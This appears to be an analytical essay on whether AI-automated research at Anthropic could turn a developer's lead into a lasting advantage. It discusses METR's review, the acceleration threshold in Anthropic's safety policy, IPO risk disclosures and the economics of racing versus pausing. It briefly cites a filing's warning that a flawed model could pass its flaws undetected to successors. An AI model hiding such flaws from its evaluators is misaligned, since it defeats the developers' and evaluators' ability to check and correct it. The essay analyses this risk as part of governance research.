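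This estimate is very rough, and the feedback may get stronger. People still direct Anthropic's research and use AI mainly as an assistant. METR sees some signs that fully autonomous work will soon play a larger role, so the past year might be a poor guide to what happens once people are no longer needed at each step.

I would put less weight on what employees report about themselves.

Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, twice their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Yet progress was only twice as fast, so either the estimates are too high or something else, such as a shortage of computers for experiments, is holding the research back.

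METR reports that it sees no significant bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion and most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgment. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by arguing that a full account risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic evidently believes rivals could copy what is speeding up its research, which is a reason to doubt the advantage would last if the methods got out.

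The acceleration is also hard to see from outside. thezvi grants that someone looking only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace hasn't otherwise changed. One of the internal models METR studied finished training in July and was still unreleased in early November, more than three months later. Rivals have usually taken about that long to match a public model. Comparing public releases may therefore miss much of the lead that matters for research.

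### What Anthropic tells its investors

In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, using AI to build better AI is Anthropic's core business plan, and the company claims it will lose to its rivals otherwise. This is a much stronger commercial reason to race than a few months of extra sales.

Anthropic has also told investors that it has met the threshold for AI-driven acceleration in its safety policy. The policy defines this as making two years' worth of progress, at the baseline pace, in one year. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and further acceleration must seem likely. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November it wrote that it had. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the policy allows Anthropic to count expected as well as observed progress. Anthropic based its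 decision on what it expects from future models. The day before, it had judged that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the threshold earlier, by 15 July. METR calculated that figures in the private version of the report implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. Still, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic lean towards thinking the company had not crossed it by then.

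Meeting the threshold doesn't mean Claude can replace Anthropic's researchers. The policy has a separate test for that, and Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to passing it.

Anthropic has also told investors why it might need to slow down. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* quotes the company's warning that its models' capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, a flawed model could pass its flaws to its successors in ways that are hard to detect, and new models could arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* reports that the founders, in their letter to investors, accept that safe development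 may require a slower pace, especially when AI itself is speeding up progress.

### The case against a breakaway

Narayanan and Kapur expect the frontier to stay competitive. They consider it "highly implausible" that one or more developers will use recursive self-improvement to escape the industry's ordinary economics, and they note that this would be unprecedented. They leave the full argument to a longer paper, but their essay gives one reason to expect rivals to keep up. Knowledge about AI spreads quickly, and developers have adopted each major approach, from larger models to reinforcement learning, at nearly the same time.

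That record comes mostly from the period when people did the research, so the pattern may not hold when AI does it. The past year offers a small test: if METR is right, Anthropic improved about twice as fast as before, yet it didn't pull away from the other leaders. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and, according to OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra have each outscored one of Anthropic's newest models. Rivals may have sped up too, or Anthropic may not have released its best models. METR studied only Anthropic, so we can't tell which from its report.

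Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* treats self-improvement as the extreme case of a product that gets better through use, as Google's search engine did. It gives two reasons why improvement through use might protect AI developers less than it protected Google. First, the data that would improve a model often belongs to customers, who usually forbid developers to train on it. Second, the gap between the leading AI developers and open-weight models is much smaller than Google's lead over Microsoft in search data.

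Both reasons are weaker when the work is AI research. The developer is its own customer, so it already owns the records of which experiments worked. A small gap can also become large if the feedback is strong enough, as the growth example shows. The strength of the feedback therefore matters more than the size of the initial gap, and the evidence from Anthropic so far suggests that the feedback is fairly weak.

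### When is it worth being ahead?

If leads fade until AI research becomes largely automated and compound after that, their value depends on when a developer has them. Suppose half of any lead disappears every three months as rivals catch up. A three-month lead held two years before research is largely automated would shrink to about eight hours by that point. If only a tenth disappeared every three months, 39 days would remain. The actual rate may be somewhere in between, since rivals quickly matched most of OpenAI's models but OpenAI usually regained first place.

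A short early pause should therefore do little harm, as long as the developer can catch up before the threshold. A slower pace is much more dangerous. A developer that works at 80 percent of the frontier's pace for two years ends up almost five months behind, which is about the delay in the growth example. If the feedback were as strong as in that example, its rival would be five times as capable six months later.

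This complicates safety, because a developer has the most to lose from restraint just when restraint would most help everyone else. Pausing before the threshold means losing some sales, but near it the developer may fear losing its place for good. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic makes pausing conditional on rival developers "in multiple countries" stopping too.

### How much computing does early revenue buy?

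An early lead could still matter if it brings in money for computers that the developer uses at the threshold. A developer with 10 percent more computing power than its rival might do research 10 percent faster, which would put it 2.4 months further ahead after two years. Unlike the feedback in the growth example, this lengthens the lead in months.

Revenue has paid for most of Anthropic's computing so far. In mid-2026 the company still had over nine-tenths of the money it had raised, so sales must have covered nearly all of its spending. A developer with no customers would have had to spend far more of its investors' money on the same computing.

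But the profit from a single lead would buy little extra research progress. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or about $40 billion at an annual rate. The fading lead from the earlier example, worth $291 million, would pay for 0.7 percent more computing over a year. If research sped up by the same percentage, the developer would gain less than three days. The sticky lead, worth $2.87 billion, would gain it about 26 days. These gains would be larger if the developer spent all the money on research machines, since much of its existing computing serves customers. They would be smaller if extra machines brought diminishing returns.

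Investors can provide much more money, and faster. Anthropic expected to receive $84.6 billion after fees from its IPO and a private share sale, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). That would pay for about two years of computing at the third-quarter rate. Investors presumably offered this much partly because sales had grown so fast, which suggests that early revenue may matter more as proof of a good business than as cash.

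Some rivals don't need AI revenue. Meta, which earns its money from advertising, was trying to raise up to $95 billion from shareholders in autumn 2026. It can reach the threshold with plenty of computers even if it has never led, although its record suggests that money alone won't give it the lead.

### A threshold that nobody can date

The argument for pausing early assumes that developers know how far away the threshold is. Suppose that racing costs a developer $500 million a quarter and wins the fading lead worth $291 million, a net loss of $209 million, but that being ahead at the threshold would bring another $10 billion. If the developer knew that the threshold was eight quarters away, it would hold back for seven quarters and race in the eighth. If the threshold were equally likely to come in any of the eight, racing in the first quarter would bring an expected $1.25 billion, more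 than enough to cover the $209 million loss, and the developer would race throughout.

Racing is worthwhile if the developer sees even a 2.1 percent chance that the threshold will come in the next quarter. Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, put the probability that an AI will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at 60 percent or more, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Spread evenly from his forecast in May 2026 to the end of 2028, 60 percent is almost 6 percent per quarter.

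But an AI could train its successor without making a lead decisive. If there were only a one-in-ten chance that doing so would make the lead decisive, the probability per quarter would fall to about 0.6 percent, and racing for $10 billion would no longer be profitable. Racing for $100 billion, about 5 percent of Anthropic's market value at the start of December, would be. So someone who shares Narayanan and Kapur's doubts can still find racing profitable if the prize is big enough.

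Developers can't count on a warning either, so one that plans to hold back until the threshold is in sight might pass it without noticing. Anthropic told investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and said a week later that this had already happened. Benchmark scores show that research has sped up only after the research is done.

The same calculation can favor restraint once it includes the danger of racing. A company worth $2 trillion that adds one percentage point to its own risk of losing everything loses $20 billion in expected value, twice the prize in the example. It would do better to slow down if its rivals did too. If they raced anyway, it would still face much of that risk and would lose the prize as well.

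A company can't easily observe its rivals' progress when they keep their most important models internal. METR's work at Anthropic suggests a partial solution. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, but METR could still publish its main conclusions, including the estimate that progress had roughly doubled. Evaluators with similar access to every leading developer could tell the others when one developer was speeding up, without revealing how.
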